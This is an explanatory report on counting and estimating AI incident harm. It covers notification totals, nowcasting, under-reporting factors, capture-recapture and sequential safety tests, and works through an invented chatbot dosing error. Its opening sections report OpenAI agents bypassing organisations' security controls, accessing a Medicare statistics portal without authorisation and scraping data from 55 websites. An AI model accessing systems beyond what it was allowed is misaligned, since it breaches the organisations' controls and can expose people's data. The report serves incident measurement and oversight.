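OpenAI notifies an organisation if one of its models bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. It leans towards sending a notice when in doubt, including when it is unclear whether the data was meant to be public. It says a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed" or that anyone's system was compromised. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) repeats this caveat, but many readers will have seen only the number in the headline.

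In the terms used for the invented incident, some of the organisations that received notices were affected, a smaller number may have been harmed, and others were perhaps only exposed. The figure of more than 100 may include some that suffered no intrusion, and it leaves out those that OpenAI has yet to find, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of organisations affected.

Notifying when in doubt is still the right policy because, as with warnings to parents, an unnecessary notice does the recipient little harm. OpenAI could have made its total more useful by publishing separate counts of notices sent and compromises confirmed.

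### Why other counts were so different

Two other figures appeared within days of OpenAI's. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 websites.

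| Who counted | Unit | What the count includes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Recorded events | Actions in a single intrusion | More than 17,000 |
| OpenAI | Organisations | Those notified by September 26, including doubtful cases | More than 100 |
| OpenAI | Instances of user images posted online | Those found by September 25 | 53 |
| Asymmetric Security | Websites | Those whose data OpenAI's agents accessed from March to September 20 | 55 |
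| Mills's sources | Episodes | Misbehaviour in tests and in the real world, at several companies | Tens of thousands |

Mills's figure counts what models did, whether or not it affected anyone. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and some of the episodes come from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even rare misbehaviour can produce a large count. A 5% rate in 400,000 tests would give 20,000 episodes, even if nobody outside the companies was harmed. Thousands of actions can also concern one organisation, as in the Hugging Face log. The figure also comes from unnamed sources and covers more than one company, so dividing it by OpenAI's 100 organisations would not give the number of episodes per victim.

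Asymmetric's count is closer to OpenAI's, but the two still differ, partly because one organisation may run several of the 55 websites Asymmetric counted. The sites included the FBI's crime data explorer and those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data the agents collected from the 55 sites was public, so some of these visits may not have met OpenAI's criteria for a notice. The two counts can't be combined without comparing the names on each list, because adding 55 to 100 would count any organisation on both lists twice, and subtracting would assume that one list contains the other.

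Asymmetric published its first results on September 28, days after starting work. Its count is valuable mainly because it does not depend on OpenAI's search, criteria or willingness to publish. An authority that has only the provider's total cannot tell whether a low total is due to little harm or a poor search.

None of the five figures is a count of people. The 53 instances of posted images come closest, but readers cannot tell from them how many users had supplied the pictures or how many people in them had never used ChatGPT.

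### The Australian agencies

Four Australian public bodies received notices between September 10 and 24: Services Australia, which runs the statistics site for the Medicare health scheme; the New South Wales crime statistics bureau; Victoria's health department; and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation in June, and apologises.

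Even this small group is difficult to count. TechSpot reports that the only confirmed unauthorised access was to the Medicare statistics portal, and that the agents' dealings with the other government sites involved public information. The count is therefore four organisations if it is based on notices, but one if it is based on confirmed access. No patients are known to have been harmed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. Zahn makes the stronger claim that the model accessed no such records. OpenAI's finding supports that claim only if the logs would have shown the access.

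OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI's review found the access in mid-August, and the company told Services Australia on September 10, nearly four weeks after finding it and 84 days after it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the invented incident, a warning four weeks after discovery would come far too late.

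Part of the delay was on the recipient's side. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it on September 11. Services Australia informed the national cybersecurity agency on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after the email arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, drawing on officials' emails and texts.

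A provider can avoid much of this by agreeing with each high-risk customer on a contact who is reachable at any hour, and by calling if nobody acknowledges the notice. Organisations with no connection to the provider are harder to reach, since it has no contract with them and may have only a public address. Calling Services Australia on September 11 would have shown whether anyone there had understood what the email was about.

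## Correcting for late and missing reports

In the invented incident, the provider estimates that the model gave 15,000 wrong answers in its own apps, and another 10,000 through business customers if the fault was equally common there. The provider can't tell from these figures how many parents gave their child the wrong dose, because the logs don't record what parents did after reading the answer. It has to rely on people reporting what happened, and after two days it has 44 reports. Some parents who will complain have not done so yet, and most of those who gave a wrong dose never will. Late reports eventually arrive, and the provider can then use them to measure how incomplete the early count was. It can't do this for reports that are never made, so the two problems need different corrections.

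### How reports arrive

News of a wrong dose can reach the provider or the authorities through several channels. The delays in the table are rough expectations for the invented incident, except those for the databases.

| Channel | Likely delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the app | Minutes to hours | Only people who notice the error use them |
| Support tickets | Hours to days | A pharmacy's customers complain to the pharmacy, not the provider |
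| Poison centres | Minutes to hours, but longer to reach the provider | Larger overdoses and frightened parents; callers may not mention a chatbot |
| Hospitals | Days to months | Severe cases; records rarely say where the dose came from |
| Complaints to regulators | Days to weeks | People who know which regulator is responsible |
| News-based databases | Days to years | Cases that interest journalists |

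A poison centre may hear of an overdose before anyone else, but the call helps the estimate only if staff ask where the parent got the dosing advice. The provider can ask poison centres on the first day of the incident to include that question.

Databases built from news reports are too slow for an estimate within 48 hours. In September 2026, the newest entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database included a five-week-old story about an AI note-taking tool that added false drug use to a patient's record, and a story from October 2022. The OECD's monitor is mostly automated and probably faster. It added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. But even a faster search of the news would miss a child who is sick for an evening, because such cases don't make the news.

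Reporting delays also distort trends. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) finds large differences between African countries in how long violent events take to enter a database of armed conflicts. The most recent weeks can therefore look calmer than they were, especially in countries with longer delays. An apparent recent fall in AI incidents in a public database could likewise be due to reports that have not yet arrived.

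Companies' reports to investors add very little. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched the reports each company filed with the securities regulator over the following 12 months. The companies named only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and disclosed a directly related legal consequence for 3 more. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the risks of AI.

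The few incidents that companies did disclose mostly had large financial or legal consequences, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the silence doesn't imply a breach of the law, because companies have to tell investors only what is important to an investment decision. A fault that made hundreds of children ill but cost the company little might never appear. The 307 incidents had also already attracted enough attention to enter a public database, so the share for all incidents could be even lower. (Duties to tell the authorities are a separate matter and still changing: in October 2026, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately.)

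*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 incidents, also finds that developers and users report too little. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, suggests that developers stay silent because a detailed record of harm could become evidence against them in court. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. In the invented incident, the 44 reports the provider has to work with are of this kind.

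### Reports that are still on their way

A *nowcast* is an estimate of how many events have already happened, allowing for reports that have not yet arrived. Insurers developed the basic method for late claims, and epidemiologists use it for late reports of disease. The method requires the date each event happened and the date somebody reported it.

Suppose that 20% of the reports about a given day's wrong doses arrive the same day and 30% arrive the next day. The table sorts the 44 reports by the date of the dose and the date of the report, and also gives the estimates.

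| Day of the wrong dose | Reported on day one | Reported on day two | Still to come (estimate) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 12 | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Day two | – | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Both days | 12 | 32 | 86 | 130 |

The estimates come from a single division:

**estimated total = reports so far / share expected by now**

For day one, the provider has 30 reports and expects these to be 50% of the total, so it estimates a total of 30 / 0.5 = 60. For day two, it has 14 reports and expects these to be 20%, so it estimates 14 / 0.2 = 70. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step in free software for health agencies. Epidemiologists call such a table a *reporting triangle*, because the known counts form a triangle once the table covers more days.

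The raw count fell by about half on the second day, from 30 to 14, but the corrected count rose by a sixth. A manager who saw only the raw counts might conclude that the fault was disappearing and leave the update live.

The total of 130 is uncertain even if the assumed delays are exactly right. Chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 95 to 165, mostly because each of the 14 reports for day two is counted as five. Errors in the assumed delays matter about as much. If 15% of reports came the same day instead of 20%, the total would be about 160, and at 25% it would be about 110.

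Johnson and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by repeating the nowcast for past dates and comparing the results with the reports that eventually came in. By default, their software uses three times as many days of data as the longest delay. A two-day-old incident does not have that much data, so the provider has to estimate the delays from other reports, which the software also allows for new outbreaks. The provider could use earlier complaints about wrong answers, but those delays may not match. A parent may report a wrong dose only when the child becomes ill, and how long that takes depends on the medicine.

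### When the delays change

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight nowcasting methods under realistic conditions, with research teams running them every day from November 2021 to April 2022. Same-day figures included only 50–60% of the hospitalisations that authorities eventually reported. The share rose to about 85% after 14 days, and even after 70 days corrections of more than 3% were still to come.

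The methods removed much of the resulting error. However, most teams underestimated the very long delays, which made their totals slightly too low, and almost all gave ranges that were too narrow. Those teams had months of data on a single disease, so a provider with two days of complaints should assume that the true uncertainty is at least as wide as a range like 95 to 165.

Delays also varied by place. The same-day share was above 75% in Bremen but below 50% in Saxony and Hamburg. In the invented incident, a complaint made through a pharmacy will probably take longer to reach the provider than one made through the provider's own app. Once there are enough reports, a separate nowcast for each route would be more accurate than one nowcast for both.

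Very early counts may contain too little information to be worth correcting. Xiang and Zhu (2026), in *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts*, found that only 7.6% of the bird flu outbreaks that countries eventually reported for a given week, or about one in 13, were in the international database when that week ended. A model that used this partial count did 24.7% worse at that point than an otherwise identical model that ignored it, although it did better in later weeks. In the first hours of an AI incident, when only three or four complaints have arrived, an estimate from the logs is probably more reliable than one made by dividing the number of complaints by the small percentage expected to have arrived by then.

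A change in how people record or process reports can also distort a nowcast. During the 2022 mpox outbreak in England, laboratories added an extra day of processing from June 30. In *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) added a day to the older records so that past delays would match current ones. They could do this because they worked closely with the people who handled the data. They also report that the share of cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from over 90% to about 50% after detailed questionnaires became optional.

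Both problems could occur in the invented incident. A new complaint button would shorten the delays, and busy support staff might stop asking which day the child took the medicine. The support team therefore needs to tell the person doing the nowcast about such changes on the day they happen.

### Reports that never come

The nowcast of 130 estimates how many people will eventually report a wrong dose and does not count those who never will. Xiang and Zhu demonstrated this limit in a simulation by deleting a quarter of the outbreaks before anyone could report them. No method can recover the deleted outbreaks from the database.

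To include people who never report, the provider needs an *under-reporting factor*, the number of cases that each report represents. The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic is a well-documented example. By July 23 of that year, US laboratories had confirmed 43,677 cases. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, listed the steps between an illness and a confirmed report, and used surveys, outbreak investigations and assumptions to estimate how many patients passed each one. These are their ranges for people who did not go to hospital:

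| Step | Share who pass it |
|---|---|
| The patient seeks medical care | 42–58% |
| A doctor takes a sample | 19–34% |
| The doctor sends the sample for a confirming test | 20–30% until May 12, then 5–15% |
| The test detects the virus | 90–100% |
| The case reaches the national count | 95–100% |

Multiplying the midpoints for the period until May 12 gives 0.5 × 0.265 × 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.975, or about 3%, so each confirmed case stood for about 33 people. After May 12, when doctors had new guidance to concentrate on testing hospital patients, this multiplier rose to 84. For the whole period, Reed and colleagues estimated it at 79 (90% range 47 to 148), which gave a total of about 3 million cases. For hospital patients, the multiplier was only 2.7.

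The factor kept changing. *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics* uses 700 for the entire pandemic, because many doctors soon stopped testing. The two figures are not fully comparable, since 700 is based on an estimate of everyone infected and 79 on people with symptoms. Still, continuing to multiply by 79 in the autumn would have produced estimates that were far too low.

A wrong dose of medicine is more like a drug side effect, which doctors and patients can report voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with a more thorough search for cases. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, so there were about 17 cases for each report. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or about 6 to 50 cases per report. In studies of particular serious reactions,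 the median was 85%.

The share of cases reported can vary widely, even for similar conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, the figure for severe skin reactions was 71.6%. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) divided voluntary reports in the UK by hospital records for 20 types of reaction and found ratios from 0 to 130%. A ratio above 100% means the hospital records were incomplete too, or that the two sources classified cases differently.

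Reporting is much more complete in some other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation authority, which receives reports from at least 11 systems. It is unrealistic to expect parents at home to report as completely.

If 5% of the people who gave a wrong dose report it, 130 reports mean 130 / 0.05 = 2,600 people. The 5% is an assumption, though it is close to the 6% in the median drug study. In the middle half of those studies, the rate ranged from 2% to 18%, which would put the number of people between about 720 and 6,500.

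Like Reed and colleagues, the provider can divide the 5% into steps. For example, 40% of parents might realise that something was wrong, half of those might connect it with the chatbot, and a quarter of those might report it (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05). These shares are invented, but a short survey could measure each one and show where better reporting would help most.

The factor also multiplies errors in the reports. At 20 people per report, a family that complains twice adds 20 cases that don't exist, so analysts must first remove duplicates and check the reports against the conversations. The 5% must also be the share of people who *ever* report. If it included only people who report within two days, applying it to the nowcast would correct for late reports twice. Severe cases need a separate, smaller factor, as hospital patients did in 2009, because a parent whose child is in intensive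 care is much more likely to report the answer than one whose child slept badly.

### Checking the reports against the logs

The provider can also start from the 25,000 wrong answers and estimate the *acted-on share*, the number of people who gave a wrong dose per wrong answer. If this is 10%, then 2,500 people gave a wrong dose, which is close to the 2,600 from the complaints.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because both shares are assumptions. The provider knows only that it expects 130 reports for about 25,000 wrong answers, or 0.52%, and many combinations of the two shares would produce that percentage.

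| Assumed acted-on share | People who gave a wrong dose | Share of them who must report to produce 130 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 26% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 5.2% |
| 20% | 5,000 | 2.6% |

The comparison makes some totals less likely. If only 500 people gave a wrong dose, more than a quarter of them must have reported it, a much higher share than is usual for drug reactions. But the comparison can't distinguish 2,500 from 5,000, because reporting shares of 5.2% and 2.6% are equally believable.

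Asking parents directly would be more informative than further work on either calculation. The pharmacy chain in the invented incident already plans to ask 200 parents who received a wrong dose whether they gave it. If 20 say yes, the estimated share of wrong answers acted on is 10%, with a 95% range of about 6.6% to 15%. Applied to all 25,000 wrong answers, that range gives roughly 1,600 to 3,700 people. The survey would also reach parents who never noticed the error and so wouldn't file a complaint.

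The pharmacy's customers may not be typical, however. Someone who asks a pharmacy about fever syrup probably has a sick child, while some users of a general chatbot are only curious, so the true share for all 25,000 may be lower. But counting the pharmacy's 5,000 wrong answers properly would raise the total from 25,000 to nearly 30,000, and 10% of that is about 3,000 people.

None of these totals is a count of harmed children, since many wrong doses are too small to matter.

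### Comparing two lists a month later

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Epidemiologists apply this *capture–recapture* method to lists of people. Suppose that, a month after the incident, the provider has received 130 complaints, as the nowcast predicted, and poison centres have received 100 calls about doses that came from the model. Four people are on both lists.

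If the lists are independent, the share of callers who also complained should equal the share of all the people who complained. Four of the 100 callers complained, or 4%, so the 130 complaints should be about 4% of the total. With *A* and *B* for the lengths of the two lists and *M* for the number of matches, this is

**N = A × B / M = 130 × 100 / 4 = 3,250**

This simple formula tends to give too high a total when there are few matches. Chapman's formula corrects for that:

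**N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) / (M + 1) − 1 = 131 × 101 / 5 − 1 ≈ 2,645**

The result is again close to 2,600, but it depends heavily on the number of matches, which is only 4. It would be about 3,307 with 3 matches and about 2,204 with 5. The usual approximate 95% range is 600 to 4,700, so this method also cannot confidently distinguish 2,500 from 5,000.

That range also depends on the method's conditions being met. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions, and the invented incident could violate all of them.

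| Condition | How it could fail | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | The provider's warning tells parents to call a poison centre | Too low |
| Staff match people correctly | The complaint is in the father's name and the call in his daughter's | Too high |
| Everyone has the same chance of being on a list | Parents of very sick children tend to do both | Too low |
| Both lists cover the same group | One list includes doses from a later week | Too high |

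Small errors change the estimate a lot. Suppose that six more of the people who complained called a poison centre only because the provider had told them to. There would then be 106 calls and 10 matches, and the estimate would fall to about 1,270, even though the number of children who took a wrong dose was the same. Suppose instead that 8 people were on both lists but staff recognised only 4. The correct estimate would be about 1,470, but the provider would still report 2,645. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, had match counts in single digits, and its matching software may have failed to recognise some children. In an AI incident, privacy rules may also prevent the provider and the poison centres from comparing names.

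*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because dependence between two lists can't be detected from those lists alone. A third list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) analysed three lists, from treatment services, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people in England with serious drug problems. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure impossible, but nothing in the lists showed which model was right.

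Part of the difficulty was that the police and the probation service send people to treatment. Jones and colleagues describe these people as "precaptured", like fish moved straight from the first net to the second, which give no information about how many fish are in the lake. In the invented incident, poison centres could ask callers whether someone had told them to call, and the provider could leave out calls from people who said yes.

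Parents who never noticed anything wrong are harder to account for, because they have almost no chance of appearing on either list. If only 40% of parents noticed, the 2,645 would be an estimate of those who did, and the total would be about 6,600. The close agreement with 2,600 would then be a coincidence.

### When the incident reaches the news

A news story can distort these calculations. Suppose a story on day two led parents to complain at once, so that 40% of the reports about that day arrived the same day instead of 20%. The 14 reports would then imply a total of 35 rather than 70. If the story also doubled the share of people who ever report, from 5% to 10%, each report would stand for 10 people instead of 20. In both cases, a provider that kept using the old percentages would overestimate the number of wrong doses.

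The story could instead lower the capture–recapture estimate, because parents who read it might both complain and call a poison centre, which would add matches. It would also bring in reports from people who had received a correct answer or used a different chatbot.

The provider can limit the distortion from news coverage by noting when each major story appeared and asking everyone who reports how they heard about the problem. It can then analyse reports from before and after each story separately. The provider's own warning to parents will have similar effects, but that is no reason to delay it.

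### Giving people a place to report

Better reporting channels would reduce the need for such corrections. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts if they reveal a problem with the product as a whole. Recognising an unusual rise in reports requires comparing them with the base rate. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT users submit a conversation with a note, and OpenAI withdraws a model version if the reports show widespread dangerous behaviour.

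The closest precedent is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Incident databases serve a different purpose, mostly collecting news about any AI system rather than many people's experiences with a single system. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like theirs in mainstream use for AI.

OpenAI noticed the problems with its overly agreeable GPT-4o update because enough users posted about them online. Social media works as a warning system only for faults that people want to share, such as a chatbot praising a terrible idea, which makes an entertaining screenshot. It doesn't work for less entertaining faults, such as a dose that is 30% too high.

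For the estimates above, a reporting form would need to ask only a few questions:

- On what day did the child take the medicine?
- Which conversation contained the answer?
- How did you hear about the problem?
- Have you also told a doctor, a poison centre or the pharmacy?

The first answer lets the provider make a nowcast, and the second lets it check the dose. The other answers help reveal the effect of publicity and the overlap between lists. The form should also accept reports from people without an account, because the patient is often a third party and her doctor may be the first to suspect the chatbot.

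A provider that runs the reporting system can connect reports with its logs, but it has the legal reasons for caution that McGregor describes. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent outside body and mandatory reporting in some cases. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national US database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Wei and Heim warn against combining too many aims in one system, since people may not volunteer information to an agency that can fine them for it. They cite the US aviation authority, which runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians and other groups. Using several channels would produce more duplicate reports, but also the overlapping lists that capture–recapture requires.

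Independent reporting channels matter most where nobody has logs. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) urgently call for such channels for open models and AI agents, hundreds of thousands of which had been deployed or downloaded by early 2026. If anyone could have downloaded the model in the invented incident, there would be no logged count of 25,000 wrong answers. The estimate would depend almost entirely on reports from people who received a wrong dose and a guess about how many others did not report one.

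## Separating the model's effect from what would have happened anyway

In any week, many people who use an AI model fall ill, lose money or die, and most of them would have done so without it. ChatGPT, for example, has more than 900 million weekly users. If they die at a rate of 4 per 1,000 a year, roughly half the world average, about 69,000 of them die each week. Some will have asked the chatbot about their health shortly before dying, so a death that follows a conversation may be unrelated to what the chatbot said.

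Parents also make dosing mistakes every week without using a chatbot. The provider in the invented incident has to subtract this base rate to find the attributable harm.

### Observed and expected calls

Suppose that poison centres normally expect 200 calls about wrong doses of children's medicine over the period of the incident, and that they receive 300. The excess is 100 calls. If calls arrive independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count:

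**(300 − 200) / √200 = 100 / 14.1 ≈ 7.1**

Chance almost never produces a count seven standard deviations above expectation. If the expected count is known exactly, the 95% range for the excess is about 66 to 134 calls.

The expected count is the least reliable part of this estimate. During a wave of flu, more children have a fever, so more parents give the syrup and more of them get the dose wrong. If 240 calls would be normal in such a week, the excess falls by 40%, to 60. That is still almost four standard deviations, so something unusual has clearly happened, but its estimated size is much smaller. The provider should therefore ask poison centres for call counts from the same weeks in several earlier years, not just last month's average.

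The excess doesn't show which 100 of the 300 calls are due to the model. It includes calls from parents who read about the fault and worried about a child who took the right dose, and leaves out everyone who never called.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

During an incident, people check the numbers repeatedly. A single test at the usual 5% level has a one in 20 chance of giving a false alarm. If a team tests the growing total ten times and raises the alarm at the first positive result, that chance rises to a little under 20%.

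Sequential tests set a stricter threshold to allow for this. A common one is the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe how it works:

1. Before monitoring starts, the analysts decide how often they will look, how many cases they expect by each look, and what overall chance of a false alarm they accept.
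2. They simulate many monitoring periods in which the product has no effect, and record the highest test score in each.
3. They choose a threshold that only 5% of these highest scores exceed.
4. They compute the score from the real data at every look, and raise the alarm the first time it passes the threshold.

With *O* for the observed total and *E* for the expected total, the score is

**O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)**

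or zero if *O* is no larger than *E*. This is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the observed count is at the rate that fits it best, divided by how probable it is at the base rate. For 300 calls against 200, the score is 21.6, while a typical threshold is about 4. A quarter of the way through, with 75 calls against an expected 50, the score would already have been 5.4. The poison centres could have raised the alarm then, without increasing the overall risk of a false one.

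An older version of the test required analysts to choose in advance the size of increase to test for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that for one childhood vaccine the result depended on whether they tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. If the true increase is 20%, the data fit "no increase" better than "doubled", so analysts testing for a doubling would conclude that there was no increase. MaxSPRT avoids this problem by estimating the increase from the data.

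### The Vaccine Safety Datalink's record

Davis was describing the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network through which US health care organisations and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) monitor vaccines. Every week, it compares the number of diagnoses after vaccination with the number expected. In one early success, it found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with two separate injections (95% range 1.4 to 2.7 times). The CDC then recommended separate injections for most young children's first dose.

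When a few people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine, the network's weekly data showed no increase in the disorder, and vaccination continued.

However, most of the network's alarms were false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of monitoring in a population of 9.2 million. The network watched five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and raised ten alarms, nine of which were spurious. The other led to a change in national policy. With 25 to 35 comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, chance would explain only one or two of the false alarms. MaxSPRT does not correct for the other causes, which included imprecise base rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups.

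Schuemie and colleagues measured this kind of error using 93 *negative controls*, outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparing the rates of these outcomes in vaccinated people with the previous year's rates often produced an apparent risk where there was none. Comparing each person's health just after vaccination with their own health at other times worked much better. In their data, correcting for such bias mattered more than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

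Poison centres could also use negative controls, in this case calls about poisonings unrelated to the chatbot. If calls about swallowed detergent have also risen by half, the cause is probably a busy week or a new way of recording calls.

Later corrections to the data can also undermine an alarm. Silva and Maro (2026) give an example in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* in which each of four cases has a one-in-three chance of falling in the weeks just after vaccination. All four do, which would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time. If a closer look at the records moves one case to a later week, the probability of at least three falling in those weeks by chance is 11%. Silva and Maro therefore allow for a certain number of such corrections when setting the threshold. Early in an AI incident, when staff are still sorting calls and complaints, one reclassified case can matter just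 as much.

In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 recent studies that used this kind of rapid monitoring, all on vaccines. They suggest that the method suits vaccines because exposure is brief and any harm soon follows. The same is true of a wrong dose of syrup, but not of months of conversations that gradually isolate a person more, because nobody can say in which week to look for the harm.

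### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, US authorities recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six recipients developed a rare blood clot in the brain together with a low platelet count. By then, about 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, according to *A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines*.

A Finnish study, *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, put the base rate of this combination at 0.18 cases per million people in 28 days. That gives about 1.2 expected cases among 6.8 million people, or fewer because many had received the vaccine less than 28 days earlier. With 1.2 expected, six or more would occur by chance about once in 600 times. This is weaker evidence if doctors are watching for many rare conditions. With 50 conditions, the chance that at least one would produce such a cluster is about 8%. But the cases also resembled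 those reported in Europe after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by April 21, there were 15 confirmed cases, and three of the patients had died. A model predicted that resuming vaccination would lead to 26 more cases over the following six months and prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from Covid-19. On April 23, the advisers voted 10–4 to resume, and the authorities added a warning. The pause reduced the share of adults willing to take this vaccine from 49% to 19%.

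The true number of cases was much larger than six. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* reports 54 cases among people who received the vaccine by the end of August, 39 of whom received it before the pause. Some of those 39 people fell ill only after April 13, but the authorities still acted when they knew of less than a sixth of the 39 cases.

A provider can usually act on weaker evidence than it would take to stop a vaccine in a pandemic, because going back to the previous version of a model does far less harm.

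The pause was a response to individual case reports, not to a sequential test. A test on the same vaccine shows why waiting for one is unwise. Hanson, Goddard and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, found nine confirmed cases of the syndrome within 21 days of about 483,000 doses, when the base rate predicts about 0.6. Yet the network's main weekly test never produced a signal. It compared these people with others who had received the same vaccine 22 to 42 days earlier, a group with one case. If each of the ten cases were equally likely to fall in either period, at least nine would fall in the first about 1.1% of the time. The test required a probability below 0.48% to signal.

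Other data supported the link. *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* (Abara, Gee and colleagues, 2023) covered 488 million doses and found more reports than expected after this vaccine, but not after the two others in use. When cases are few, a strict test that raises no alarm is weak evidence of safety.

### Finding the groups that report too often

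A total can also hide a group that is at much higher risk. A paper related to the reporting system that Dai and colleagues propose describes how to search complaints for such groups. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of all users. The two are connected by

**share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting**

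where *relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and *relative reporting* is its number of reports per case of harm divided by the average number. If a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members report at most 1.25 times as often as average, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The method repeats the comparison for every group each time a report arrives. In one version, the analyst makes an imaginary bet that the next report will come from a given group. If the group isn't over-represented, the winnings will rarely grow large, however long the betting goes on. To keep the risk of any false alarm across 29 groups to no more than 10%, the analyst flags a group once the stake has grown 290-fold (29 / 0.1).

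The first trial used real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the chosen threshold. That many reports had arrived by February 22, 2021 at the earliest and April 20 at the latest, before published studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. But the researchers ran the trial retrospectively and already knew which illness to look for.

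The second trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the complaints. The aim was to find groups whose financially healthy applicants were denied loans unusually often. With the threshold set at 1.2 times a group's expected share of reports, the betting version needed 403 to 638 reports on average to flag a group, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. At a threshold of 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. A less strict version was faster but less reliable. When applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to complain, the first group it flagged at one threshold had an average relative risk of only 1.05, where 1 means no added risk.

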